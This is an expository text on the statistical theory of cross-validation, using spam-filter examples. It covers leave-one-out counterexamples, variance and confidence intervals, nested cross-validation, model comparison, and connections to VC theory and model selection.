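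Divide the sample at random into $k$ equal parts $I_1, \dots, I_k$, called *folds*, and let $\hat h_{-j}$ be the rule that an algorithm $A$ returns when it trains on everything outside fold $j$. The $k$-fold estimate is the average loss on the held-out examples:

$$\hat L_{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\sum_{i \in I_j} \ell(\hat h_{-j};\, z_i).$$

When $k = n$, every fold is a single example and the method is called *leave-one-out*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had set aside one example in their 1966 argument about the generalised portrait, but only as a step in a proof. Lunts and Brailovsky, also in the Soviet Union, proposed leave-one-out in 1967 as a practical way to estimate a classifier's error. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) cites papers by the statisticians Mervyn Stone (1974) and Seymour Geisser (1975) for the $k$-fold version.

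Suppose a company has 1,000 e-mails and uses ten folds. It trains ten filters on 900 messages each and tests each filter on the other 100. If the filters make 62 mistakes in total, the estimate is 6.2%. The company then usually discards all ten and trains an eleventh filter on the full 1,000 messages, and that is the one it uses. The 6.2% might be an estimate of either of two quantities:

- **The error of the model in hand**, $L_D(\hat h)$, is the true error of the eleventh filter.
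- **The average error of the algorithm**, $\bar L_n = \mathbb{E}_S[L_D(A(S))]$, is the average true error of the filters that the same algorithm would produce from all possible samples of 1,000 messages.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that researchers often treat the performance of an algorithm and the performance of one fitted model as interchangeable. A paper might state that logistic regression performs well on some problem, which is a claim about an algorithm, and support it by testing one fitted model. A company using a fitted model cares about that model's error, whereas someone proposing a new algorithm also cares about its average error when trained on other samples. Uniform bounds and test sets both concern the error of the fitted model.

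On average over samples, cross-validation gives exactly the algorithm's average error at a slightly smaller sample size. Each message is new to the filter that classifies it, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat L_{CV}] = \bar L_{\,n - n/k}.$$

In the example, this is the average error after training on 900 messages. Filters usually improve with more data, so the estimate tends to be slightly too high for a filter trained on all 1,000. Leave-one-out almost removes this bias.

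### An unbiased estimate that is always wrong

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off on every sample. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each message is labeled spam, and the learner looks only at the number of spam messages in its training sample. It returns a filter that flags everything if that number is odd and one that flags nothing if it is even. Both filters have a true error of one half.

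Leave-one-out gets every prediction right on a sample with an even number of spam messages, so its error estimate is 0. If the held-out message is spam, the others contain an odd number of spam messages, so the filter correctly flags it. If the held-out message is legitimate, the others contain an even number, so the filter correctly lets it through. If the sample has an odd number of spam messages, the same reasoning shows that every prediction is wrong and the estimate is 1. Both cases are equally likely, so the estimate averages one half, which is the true error, but it is off by one half every time, however large the sample.

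The training error of this learner is close to its true error. The learner can return only two rules, so the union bound with $N = 2$ limits the gap between the two errors to 0.047 with 1,000 messages at 95% confidence. Having so few rules does not make leave-one-out accurate, because the learner reverses all its predictions when one spam message is removed from the sample.

Larger folds solve the problem in this example. With folds of two messages, the estimate equals the fraction of spam in the sample if the number of spam messages is even, and the fraction of legitimate mail if that number is odd. Both fractions are close to one half in a large sample. Still, the example shows that no useful guarantee for leave-one-out can cover every learner.

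### Guarantees for large folds and for local rules

For larger folds there is a guarantee that covers every learner. In *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), Blum, Kalai and Langford compared the $k$-fold estimate with a single test on one fold. Let

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_D(\hat h_{-j})$$

be the average true error of the $k$ rules. This is also the true error of a filter that picks one of the $k$ rules at random for each message. The difference between a rule's error rate on its own fold and its true error is the error of an ordinary held-out estimate with $n/k$ examples. $\hat L_{CV} - R$ is the average of $k$ such differences. By Jensen's inequality, averaging quantities with the same distribution cannot increase the expected value of any convex function of them, such as the square. The $k$-fold estimate is therefore at least as accurate as the single test. Blum and his co-authors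 proved that it is strictly more accurate for $2 < k < n$ on any nontrivial problem, provided the learner ignores the order of the examples.

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses an exponential, which is also convex, so the same step gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat L_{CV} - R| \geq \epsilon\,\big] \leq 2e^{-2(n/k)\epsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 e-mails and ten folds, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.043, the same as for a test set of 1,000. For leave-one-out, each fold holds $n/k = 1$ message, so the bound is vacuous. It has to be, because in the coin-flip example leave-one-out on a million messages is exactly as variable as a test on one message.

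Leave-one-out does have a guarantee for *local* rules, whose prediction at any point depends on only a few nearby training examples. Devroye and Wagner studied them in 1979, following work by Rogers and Wagner. Take the rule that lets the $q$ nearest training messages vote. Deleting one training message at random changes its prediction on a new message with probability at most $q/n$, because the deleted message is rarely one of the voters. In the form given in Devroye's later textbook with Györfi and Lugosi, the result is

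$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat L_{CV} - L_D(\hat h))^2\big] \leq \frac{6q+1}{n}$$

for every distribution. This bound concerns the model in hand. With $q = 1$ and 100,000 messages, the typical difference is at most 0.008, and by Chebyshev's inequality it is below 0.037 with 95% confidence.

A uniform bound gives no useful information about the nearest-neighbour rule, which fits any set of distinct training messages perfectly. In the earlier example, where each label is 1 with probability 0.9, the rule's training error is 0 and its true error is 0.18. Leave-one-out compares each label with that of the nearest other message, so its estimate also averages 0.18.

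### Least squares

A cross-validation estimate can be close to the fitted model's true error without reflecting anything particular to that model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least-squares regression the estimate hardly reflects the particular model at all. They assume that $y = x\cdot\theta + \text{noise}$, with Gaussian noise of constant variance $\sigma^2$, and measure squared error. The learner estimates the coefficients $\theta$ by the vector $\hat\theta$ that minimises the squared error on the sample.

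The proof has three steps. First, adding $x_i\cdot\kappa$ to every target value $y_i$, for some fixed vector $\kappa$, shifts every least-squares fit by $\kappa$, so the held-out prediction errors and the cross-validation estimate don't change. Taking $\kappa = -\hat\theta$ turns the targets into the residuals $y_i - x_i\cdot\hat\theta$, so the estimate depends only on the inputs and these residuals. Second, the true error of the fitted model depends only on $\hat\theta$. Third, it is a classical result that in this model the residuals and $\hat\theta$ are independent given the inputs. The cross-validation estimate and the true error of the fitted model are therefore also independent given the inputs.

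Bates and his co-authors describe two analysts who have the same inputs but separately drawn target values. They say the second analyst's cross-validation result estimates the error of the first analyst's model just as well as the first analyst's own result does.

The inputs themselves explain little of the variation in true error. With 20 independent Gaussian features, 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the average error of least squares is

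$$1 + \frac{20}{100 - 20 - 1} \approx 1.25.$$

A fitted model's error varies around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.09, of which differences in the inputs alone would give only about 0.01. In a simulation of this case, the correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's error was below 1%. Bates and colleagues prove that this correlation tends to zero as the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion.

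In this example, the ten-fold estimate has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so its typical error is only about a tenth larger when it estimates the error of the model in hand than when it estimates the algorithm's average error. If the number of features stays fixed while the sample grows, the difference between these two targets becomes negligible. The bias from smaller training sets is also small here. The average error is 1.29 after training on 90 examples, as in ten-fold cross-validation, and 1.256 after training on 99. But if the number of features grows in proportion to the sample, the bias of ten-fold cross-validation does not vanish, and one needs more folds as $n$ grows.

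The proof also covers the bootstrap, Mallows's $C_p$ (a correction to training error) and the practice of testing on a split and then retraining on all the data. It does not cover learning algorithms other than least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, the correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's error was small, but larger than for least squares. In a separate simulation of linear regression, penalising large coefficients raised the correlation to as much as 15%. Bates and colleagues suggest that a penalised model overfits less, so the estimate can track the model's error slightly.

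### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

Researchers usually compute a margin of error for $\hat L_{CV}$ by treating the $n$ held-out losses as independent, which makes the standard error their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. Bates and colleagues tested intervals based on this standard error on simulated data with 90 examples and 1,000 features, four of which affected the label. They used logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10% miss rate.

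The losses are dependent because they share training data. Two messages in the same fold face the same filter, so if that filter happens to be poor, both losses tend to be higher. Two messages in different folds face different filters, but with ten folds those filters share eight ninths of their training data, and each message also helped to train the filter that classifies the other. Let $a_1$ be the variance of one loss, $a_2$ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance of two losses in different folds. If each fold holds $m$ examples, each loss shares its fold with $m-1$ others and has $n-m$ in other folds, so

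$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat L_{CV}) = \frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n},$$

while the usual method keeps only $a_1/n$. Very weak dependence is enough to cause trouble. In the example with 90 examples, the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate. Each loss has 89 others to correlate with, so an average correlation of about 0.018 accounts for the whole discrepancy.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the variance based on a single run of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution, so estimating $a_2$ and $a_3$ from the losses cannot give an unbiased correction to the formula in general. Their proof centers on estimators built from squares and products of the losses. If $\mu$ is the expected loss, the expected square of a loss is $a_1 + \mu^2$, and the expected product of two losses is $a_2 + \mu^2$ or $a_3 + \mu^2$. The coefficients of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$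 in the variance formula add up to 1, so any combination of squares and products with those coefficients has an expected value equal to the variance plus $\mu^2$, and nothing else in the data can remove the $\mu^2$. If all the losses in a run are high, we cannot tell from that run whether the algorithm has a high average error or the losses happened to rise together.

### Nested cross-validation

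Bates and colleagues get around this by running cross-validation many times inside the data. They set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the rest, which gives an estimate $\hat L_{in}$. They also train a model $\hat h_{in}$ on all of the rest and measure its average loss $\hat L_{out}$ on the fold they set aside. That fold played no part in training or in the inner estimate, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat L_{in} - \hat L_{out})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat L_{in} - L_D(\hat h_{in}))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat L_{out} - L_D(\hat h_{in}))^2\big].$$

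The left side can be measured directly, and the last term is the variance of an ordinary held-out estimate, which is easy to compute. Subtracting the last term from the left side gives the mean squared error of cross-validation. The procedure averages this difference over all folds and about 200 random ways of forming them, rescales it for the smaller sample, and uses the result to set the interval's width.

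The intervals are for the error of the model in hand, even though cross-validation estimates the average error more precisely. Bates and colleagues chose this target because the subtraction gives the mean squared error for it, and they knew of no similar way to get the mean squared error for the average. The table shows the share of intervals that missed the error of the model in hand, which should be 10%. For the single split, they tested on a fifth of the data and then retrained on all of it.

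| Data | Ordinary | Nested | Single split | Width of nested intervals (ordinary = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features, 100 examples | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.23 |
| Logistic regression, 1,000 correlated features, 90 examples | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.80 |
| Linear regression, 500 features, 100 examples | 27% | 5% | 15% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates in US communities, 50 examples | 24% | 14% | 34% | 2.82 |
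| Crime rates in US communities, 100 examples | 17% | 9% | 25% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats from radar data, 50 examples | 14% | 8% | 35% | 1.21 |

Nested cross-validation intervals had a miss rate closer to 10% than the ordinary intervals in every row, though they still missed too often in two of them. Nested cross-validation needs about 1,000 times as many model fits, which took about ten seconds for the small logistic regression with 90 examples but would be infeasible for a large neural network. The ordinary intervals improve with more data. For least squares with 20 features, they were poor until the sample reached about 400.

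### When the usual interval is valid

The usual interval is correct in large samples if the target is $R$, the average true error of the $k$ rules that cross-validation trained. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved a central limit theorem for this target:

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat L_{CV} - R)}{\sigma_n} \;\longrightarrow\; N(0,1).$$

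Each example has an average loss, taken over all the training sets the rule might have had, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of that average loss across examples.

The theorem requires the algorithm to have a property called *loss stability*. Replacing one training example changes the difference between the learned rule's loss on a fresh example and the rule's true error. Let $\gamma$ be the expected square of that change. The algorithm is loss stable if $n\gamma/\sigma_n^2$ tends to zero. Under this condition, the difference depends almost entirely on the fresh example, so $\hat L_{CV} - R$ behaves like an average of $n$ independent terms even though the training sets overlap.

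The regularised learner from the convex problem meets the condition if its penalty $\lambda$ stays fixed and $\sigma_n^2$ does not shrink. Replacing one example changes any loss by at most $4/(\lambda n)$, which makes $\gamma$ of order $1/n^2$. The learner that counts spam fails the condition because replacing one training example with a fresh one switches the count between odd and even half of the time. Its $\gamma$ is therefore one half at every sample size, while $\sigma_n^2$ is zero.

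For right-or-wrong losses, Bayle and his co-authors estimate $\sigma_n^2$ by $\hat L_{CV}(1 - \hat L_{CV})$. With 62 mistakes on 1,000 messages, the 95% interval is 6.2% plus or minus 1.5 points. A single fold of 100 messages with the same error rate would give plus or minus 4.7 points. In experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with samples of 700 to 11,000, their intervals had close to the intended coverage and were the narrowest of the methods compared. Stronger stability assumptions give intervals that hold at every sample size, but for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) the narrowest of these was 91 times wider than the widest interval from the central limit theorem.

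The interval is almost identical to the one that failed in simulations by Bates and colleagues. They suggest it failed because samples of 50 to 100 may be too small for the limit to apply, especially with many features, and because their target was different.

O'Connell and Speiser's analysis of the variance makes the effect of the target precise. Each example affects the estimate both when it is tested and when it helps to train the other rules. For $k$-fold cross-validation, the variance around the algorithm's average error is approximately

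$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance due to testing, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance due to training, and $\gamma_0$ is the covariance between an example's testing and training effects. The usual formula estimates only $\sigma_V^2/n$. That is enough when the target is $R$, which changes with the trained rules. The algorithm's average error does not change with them, so the training terms also matter when it is the target. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) gives a stability condition under which the two targets coincide. In O'Connell and Speiser's terms, they coincide when $\sigma_T^2 = 0$.

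The training terms vanish in large samples when the learner minimises the same smooth loss that cross-validation reports, because near the minimum a small change in the rule barely changes its expected loss. They can be large when the two losses differ. In a simulation that scored predicted probabilities by their squared error, O'Connell and Speiser found that the training terms made up 45% of the leading part of the variance. A nominal 95% interval that leaves out that much variance would cover the average error only about 85% of the time.

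In *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) include the training terms by repeating the whole of cross-validation on each resample of the data. They use a statistical model to separate out the spread caused by the random splits, which avoids averaging over hundreds of splits for every resample. Their intervals are for the algorithm's average performance.

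### The number of folds

O'Connell and Speiser show that leave-one-out generally does not have a high variance, although many practitioners believe it does because its training sets overlap almost completely. The leading term of the variance does not depend on the number of folds if the algorithm behaves the same way at the training sizes compared. If the variance due to sampling does not rise with the size of the training set, leave-one-out has the smallest variance in the $k$-fold family, up to terms much smaller than $1/n^2$.

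O'Connell and Speiser's result does not apply to the learner that counts spam, whose leave-one-out variance is one quarter at every sample size. The result assumes that the joint effects of labels are small, but all of this learner's variance comes from the joint effect of all $n$ labels, because knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict whether the total is odd or even.

How the folds are formed can matter more than how many there are. Ten independent random splits, each testing a tenth of the data, use as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation, but they leave about 35% of the examples untested and test others several times. When the training terms are negligible, the resulting variance is about 1.9 times that of ten-fold cross-validation. Repeating $k$-fold cross-validation with new random folds reduces only the variance that comes from forming the folds. The spread of the repeated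 estimates is therefore far too small to serve as a standard error.

### Comparing two models

To compare two algorithms, one can apply cross-validation to the difference between their losses on each example. The central limit theorem can still apply, but its condition is harder to meet. When the algorithms make nearly the same predictions, the differences are tiny, so $\sigma_n^2$ is tiny and $\gamma$ has to be even smaller.

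Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, prove that the condition can fail for a comparison of two algorithms even when each algorithm satisfies it individually. They compare two versions of the *Lasso* with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. The data are very favourable, with independent Gaussian features and a truly linear relationship in which some features have no effect.

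Soft-thresholding, a simplified version of the Lasso, shows where the trouble comes from. It moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/n$, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that. Raising the penalty from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \delta$ changes a coefficient by $\delta/n$ if it stays nonzero and by 0 if it was already zero.

For a feature that has no effect, the least-squares coefficient is random noise of size about $1/\sqrt n$. The penalties that people choose in practice put the threshold at about the same size. Replacing one training example moves the coefficient by about $1/n$, which carries it across the threshold with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$. When that happens, the difference between the two models changes by about $\delta/n$. The expected squared change $\gamma$ is therefore of order

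$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{1}{n^2} = n^{-5/2}.$$

The features that have an effect give a $\sigma_n^2$ of order $n^{-2}$, so $n\gamma/\sigma_n^2$ is of order $\sqrt n$ and grows with the sample size when it should shrink. In simulations, intervals for a single Lasso had accurate coverage, but intervals for the difference between two Lassos missed the true difference far too often, a problem that collecting more data does not fix.

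In their 2020 experiments, Bayle and his co-authors weakened the regularisation of a neural network and let the trees in a random forest grow deeper. With these changes, every test for comparing algorithms gave too many false positives, except the simple held-out test. The intervals for individual algorithms remained good.

### Testing an algorithm without assumptions

Someone who knows nothing about an algorithm cannot check in advance that it is stable, and may want a guarantee that does not assume stability. Luo and Barber prove that such a guarantee on the algorithm's average error requires far more data than one training run uses. They consider *black-box* tests, such as cross-validation, which can run the algorithm any number of times on any data, real or simulated, but cannot examine how it works.

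Suppose we have 10,000 labelled messages and want to know an algorithm's average error when it trains on 999. One valid test is to divide the messages into ten batches of 1,000, then train on 999 messages in each batch and test on the remaining one. This gives ten independent trials. Even if all ten predictions are right, the exact binomial upper limit on the average error is 26% at 95% confidence. Luo and Barber show that a test this simple is already close to the best possible, even though it uses only ten of the 10,000 messages for testing.

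To see why, suppose that 3 in 10,000 messages are "poisoned". The algorithm returns a filter that is always wrong if its training sample contains a poisoned message, and a perfect filter otherwise. A sample of 999 has a 26% chance of containing at least one, so the average error is 26%. But about 5% of the time, the whole collection of 10,000 contains no poisoned message, so every filter trained on any part of it is perfect. No black-box test can then detect the problem unless the tester guesses what a poisoned message looks like. A test with 95% confidence therefore cannot put an upper bound much below 26% on the average error, however it reuses the data.

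A particular trained model is much easier to evaluate. If the company trains one filter on 999 messages, it can use the other 9,001 as a test set to estimate that filter's error with a margin of 0.014.

Assuming that the algorithm is stable does not generally remove the limit. The algorithm in the poisoning example is already fairly stable, since replacing one training message has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the filter. Luo and Barber find that stability helps only when it is so strong that the algorithm returns essentially the same model from every sample. The model's error is then nearly equal to the algorithm's average error, and an ordinary test set measures both.

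## Why is cross-validation studied separately, and where do the two theories meet?

Uniform bounds and cross-validation both relate a rule's observed error to its true error, but their theories developed largely separately. This may have happened because the theories answer different questions, because they need different mathematics, or because different communities built them. The first two are good explanations, but the third explains little.

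### Different questions

In *The State of Tight Bounds*, Langford gives three reasons to want a bound: to judge how well a learned predictor will work, to understand what makes learning possible, and to design algorithms. Langford considers methods that test on held-out labels, including cross-validation, the best available for judging a predictor, but thinks they offer little for the other two purposes. Bounds computed from training data are weak for judging a predictor but more useful for understanding learning and designing algorithms.

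This is one researcher's opinion from 2005, though the comparisons that Kääriäinen and Langford published that year mostly support the part about judging predictors. The part about design is less clear, because practitioners constantly use cross-validation to choose an algorithm's settings, which is a kind of design. But cross-validation can't give them the idea for a new kind of algorithm, as the uniform bound did with structural risk minimisation.

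Cross-validation cannot establish learnability, because it estimates the error of one algorithm on one distribution, while a proof that blacklists are learnable covers every distribution. The research notebook *Learning Theory (Formal, Computational or Statistical)* (2025) sorts most results of the theory into three kinds: proofs that a successful learner exists, calculations of how much data it needs, and new learners with other desirable properties. A company that wants to know whether its filter's error is nearer 6% or 12% needs the estimate from cross-validation, because a proof of learnability doesn't provide one.

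Error estimation also has to account for the learning algorithm, which uniform convergence does not. Devroye and colleagues write that no single method of estimating error from the training data can work for all classification rules. They recommend studying each rule with an estimate that suits it, and avoiding rules with no known good estimate. For example, leave-one-out suits the nearest-neighbour rule but fails for the learner that counts spam, and the reverse is true of training error.

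For some rules, even the best error estimate has limited accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely types of message, and a coin flip has already set the correct label of each type. A filter stores the label of every type in its training sample and lets all other types through. After 1,000 training messages, about 368 types have not appeared in the sample, and the filter's true error is the number of spam types among them divided by 1,000. This error averages 0.184 and varies by about 0.01, depending on coin flips that the sample contains no information about. Devroye and colleagues use this construction to prove that every error estimate for such a filter, including cross-validation, is off by at least $1/\sqrt{32n}$ on average for some distribution. They leave open whether there is a rule for which no estimate works on all distributions.

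The two theories' questions overlap, however. Uniform bounds can be used to estimate error loosely, and some research on cross-validation considers the worst distribution. In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) study how accurate cross-validation can be for an ERM rule when nothing is known about the distribution.

### Different mathematics

A uniform bound controls the largest deviation over a class, and the union bound can do this without information about how the deviations of different rules depend on one another. Cross-validation involves only $k$ rules, but it averages their errors, and the accuracy of that average is affected by how the errors depend on one another. Nachum and colleagues split the mean squared error of cross-validation into two main parts. One measures how far the average true error of the $k$ rules is from the true error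 of the rule trained on all the data. The other is the covariance between the errors on different folds.

Their main test case is the *majority* learner, which ignores the messages and always predicts the more common label in its training sample. Its class has only two rules, so the uniform bound is trivial. Cross-validation is much harder to analyse. Take 1,000 messages whose labels are fair coin flips, so that both rules have a true error of one half. If the sample contains exactly 500 spam messages, leaving one out makes the other label the majority, and leave-one-out gets every prediction wrong. Its estimate is then 1. The probability of an exact tie is about 2.5%, which gives

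$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat L_{CV} - L_D(\hat h))^2\big] \;\approx\; 0.025 \times 0.5^2 + 0.00025 \;\approx\; 0.0066.$$

The term 0.00025 comes from ordinary sampling variation, and it is also the mean squared error of the training error here. Leave-one-out's mean squared error is therefore about 26 times as large, even though the ERM rule chooses between only two hypotheses. If 60% of the messages were spam, exact ties would almost never happen and the problem would disappear.

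Nachum and colleagues prove that for every ERM rule there is a distribution on which the mean squared error of $k$-fold cross-validation is at least of order $\sqrt k/n$, compared with $1/n$ for a test set of $n$ examples. For the majority learner, three folds are enough to reach order $1/n$. An earlier bound based on loss stability gives only $1/\sqrt n$ for this learner, whatever the number of folds, because it does not use the covariance between folds. Some learners, for which stability is the main difficulty, do better with many folds. For others, cross-validation is no better than testing on a single fold, up to a constant factor.

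### Different communities

Uniform bounds came from control theory and computer science, and cross-validation came mostly from statistics. These different origins may partly explain why the theories are separate, though several people worked on both.

Thomas Cover proposed a leave-one-out estimate in 1969. According to the preface of Devroye and colleagues' book, Cover and Terry Wagner were also among the few who saw the potential of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work when it was little known. In 1974 Wagner asked Luc Devroye to read that work in preparation for a doctoral dissertation. Wagner and Devroye later proved some of the earliest guarantees for leave-one-out, using the stability of the rule rather than the VC dimension.

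The 1996 book by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi also keeps the subjects apart. Chapters 12 to 14 cover VC theory, while chapters 8, 22 to 24 and 31 cover error estimates, with leave-one-out in chapter 24. They had contributed to both theories, so the separation probably reflects the mathematics more than a lack of contact between the two fields.

### When leave-one-out is not much worse than training error

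The two theories meet in a result that Michael Kearns and Dana Ron published in 1999. They sought a *sanity-check bound*, a guarantee that the leave-one-out estimate of true error is not much worse than training error. People normally expect leave-one-out to be much better, but for most algorithms nobody had proved even this much. According to Nachum and colleagues, Kearns and Ron proved such a bound for ERM over classes of finite VC dimension. *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors* (2010) notes that Kearns and Ron's arguments rely on VC theory.

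A short version of the argument starts from the fact that, for ERM, the leave-one-out estimate is never below the training error. Suppose the chosen rule $\hat h$ makes $K$ mistakes on the whole sample, including one on example $i$. It makes $K-1$ mistakes on the other examples, so the rule trained without example $i$ makes at most $K-1$ mistakes on them. If this rule were right about example $i$, it would make at most $K-1$ mistakes on the whole sample, but $K$ is the minimum. So every training mistake is also a leave-one-out mistake.

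Uniform convergence then limits how far above the training error the estimate can be on average. Write $\Delta_n$ for the largest deviation over the class with $n$ examples. A rule trained on $n-1$ examples has a true error at most $2\Delta_{n-1}$ above the lowest in the class, while the training error of $\hat h$ is at most $\Delta_n$ below that lowest value. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L_{CV} - L_S(\hat h)\big] \;\leq\; 2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{n-1}] + \mathbb{E}[\Delta_n].$$

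The difference on the left is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the leave-one-out estimate exceeds the training error by at most the right-hand side divided by $\delta$. Since the training error is within $\Delta_n$ of the true error, the leave-one-out estimate is then within $\Delta_n$ plus that amount of the true error.

The VC dimension provides the stability here. Removing an example may change the rule that ERM returns, but the old and new rules both have true errors close to the lowest in the class, and therefore close to each other.

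Because this margin is divided by $\delta$, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% makes it five times as wide, whereas Hoeffding's margin grows by only a fifth. The majority learner shows that the extra width is partly necessary. With 1,000 coin-flip labels, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_n]$ is about 0.0126, which gives an upper bound of 7.6% on the probability that the leave-one-out estimate exceeds the training error by one half. The actual probability is 2.5%.

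Martin Anthony and Sean Holden obtained similar results for $k$-fold cross-validation in 1998. Kearns and Ron also stated a theorem that a form of stability is necessary for leave-one-out to be accurate. Nachum and colleagues found an error in this theorem and gave contrived algorithms whose true error changes a lot when examples are removed, even though cross-validation still estimates it well.

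### Choosing a model on a validation set is ERM

When a company keeps whichever of $N$ trained filters makes the fewest mistakes on $m$ other messages, the *validation set*, it is running ERM over a class of $N$ fixed rules. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, analyses selection in this way. By the union bound and the lemma that limits excess error to twice the largest deviation,

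$$\Pr\Big[L_D(\hat h) - \min_{j \leq N} L_D(h_j) > \epsilon\Big] \;\leq\; 2N e^{-m\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The bound on the choice among the filters does not involve their VC dimension, and it holds for any training data. Dependent or badly labelled training data could make all the filters poor, but would not invalidate the bound. Only the validation messages must be independent draws from the right distribution.

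One use is to choose the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour rule. With a million training messages, $N$ is a million but $\ln N$ is only 13.8, and 10,000 validation messages estimate the errors of all million rules to within 0.03 at 95% confidence. The validation set can therefore be far smaller than the training set. For infinite families, such as rules with a continuous smoothing parameter, Devroye replaces $N$ with the family's growth function. The guarantee fails if the family contains every possible rule, because the selected rule can then memorise the validation set.

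Devroye describes error estimation as only a tool in this work. The aim was to find a rule close to the best available, and an estimate of its error was a useful by-product. The uniform bound is therefore used here for its original purpose, but on held-out data.

Devroye expected cross-validation to select at least as well as a single split but could not prove it. Blum, Kalai and Langford gave a partial answer by showing that the $k$-fold estimate obeys Hoeffding's inequality with $n/k$ examples. For 100 models, 10,000 messages and ten folds, the union bound then gives a margin of 0.064, the same as for choosing among 100 finished filters on 1,000 test messages. This margin applies to the average true error of the ten rules trained for each model, not to the error of a rule retrained on all the data.

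Marcondes and Peixoto (2023), in *Distribution-Free Deviation Bounds and the Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning*, extend VC theory to the whole process of choosing a class by cross-validation and then learning a rule in it. They know of no earlier systematic study of this process. Their bounds depend on the VC dimensions of the candidate classes and on the gap between the lowest true error in the best class and that in the runner-up. If those errors are 5.0% and 5.1%, it takes a great deal of data to tell which class is better, though choosing the wrong one raises the lowest achievable error by only 0.1 percentage points. The bounds also give a reason to use a collection of classes built from knowledge of the problem. In their simulations of linear regression, a well-matched collection beat standard methods by orders of magnitude.

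### Penalties or held-out data

Structural risk minimisation selects among classes without a validation set, by adding a complexity penalty to each class's training error. In 1997 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour, Andrew Ng and Dana Ron compared such penalties with hold-out selection. They proved that for certain pairs of problems, every method that uses only the training error and complexity of each class does badly on at least one problem, while hold-out selection does well on both.

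For example, a company might have 1,000 training messages, 30% of them spam, and be choosing between a filter that lets everything through and the nearest-neighbour rule. In problem A, each message is spam with probability 0.3, whatever it contains. In problem B, spam and legitimate mail form two clearly separate groups.

| | Let everything through | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Training error in both problems | about 0.30 | 0 |
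| True error in A | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| True error in B | 0.30 | about 0 |

The training errors and the complexity of each class are the same in both problems, so a method that uses only these must make the same choice in both and will be wrong in one. A validation set of 1,000 messages would very probably identify the better candidate in each problem.

Hold-out selection trains its candidates on fewer examples. Kearns and his co-authors also showed that it can do much worse than another method only if the true error falls sharply between the reduced and the full training size. The error falls this sharply for the parity rule with the secret word list, but a typical learning curve is much smoother.

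Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, show that penalties and held-out estimates are closely related. Let $\hat h_j$ be the ERM rule in class $j$, and suppose that $R_j$ is an estimate of its true error that is rarely much too low: $\Pr[L_D(\hat h_j) > R_j + \epsilon] \leq c\,e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$ for some constants $c$ and $m$. Define the penalty as

$$C_j = R_j - L_S(\hat h_j) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln j}{m}}.$$

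The last term is a small charge for comparing many classes. The learner picks the class with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. They prove that the expected true error of the selected rule is at most

$$\min_j \Big[\inf_{h \in H_j} L_D(h) + \mathbb{E}[C_j]\Big] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(ce)}{2m}}.$$

Any good error estimate can therefore serve as a penalty, and the better the estimate, the better the selection. If $R_j$ is the error on a validation set of $m$ examples, the training error cancels out of the sum, and the method becomes hold-out selection with a small extra term. The main part of the penalty then measures the generalisation gap, whereas a VC penalty is an upper bound on that gap for the worst distribution. For the linear filter with ten inputs, 10,000 training messages and a true gap of 0.01, the VC penalty of Bartlett and colleagues is about 0.105, before adding the term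 for comparing classes.

They also propose a penalty that combines the two approaches, the *maximal discrepancy*, which is the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between the error on the first half of the sample and the error on the second half. To compute it, a learner flips the labels in the first half and runs ERM. If the lowest training error on the altered sample is $e$, the maximal discrepancy is $1-2e$. Like Rademacher complexity, it depends on the messages actually received, but it takes its largest value, 1, for any class that can fit every labelling, so it has the same value for problems A and B.

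### Reusing a test set

In practice, developers look at a test score, change the model and test again on the same data. Later models depend on the test set, so the bound for $N$ fixed filters does not cover them.

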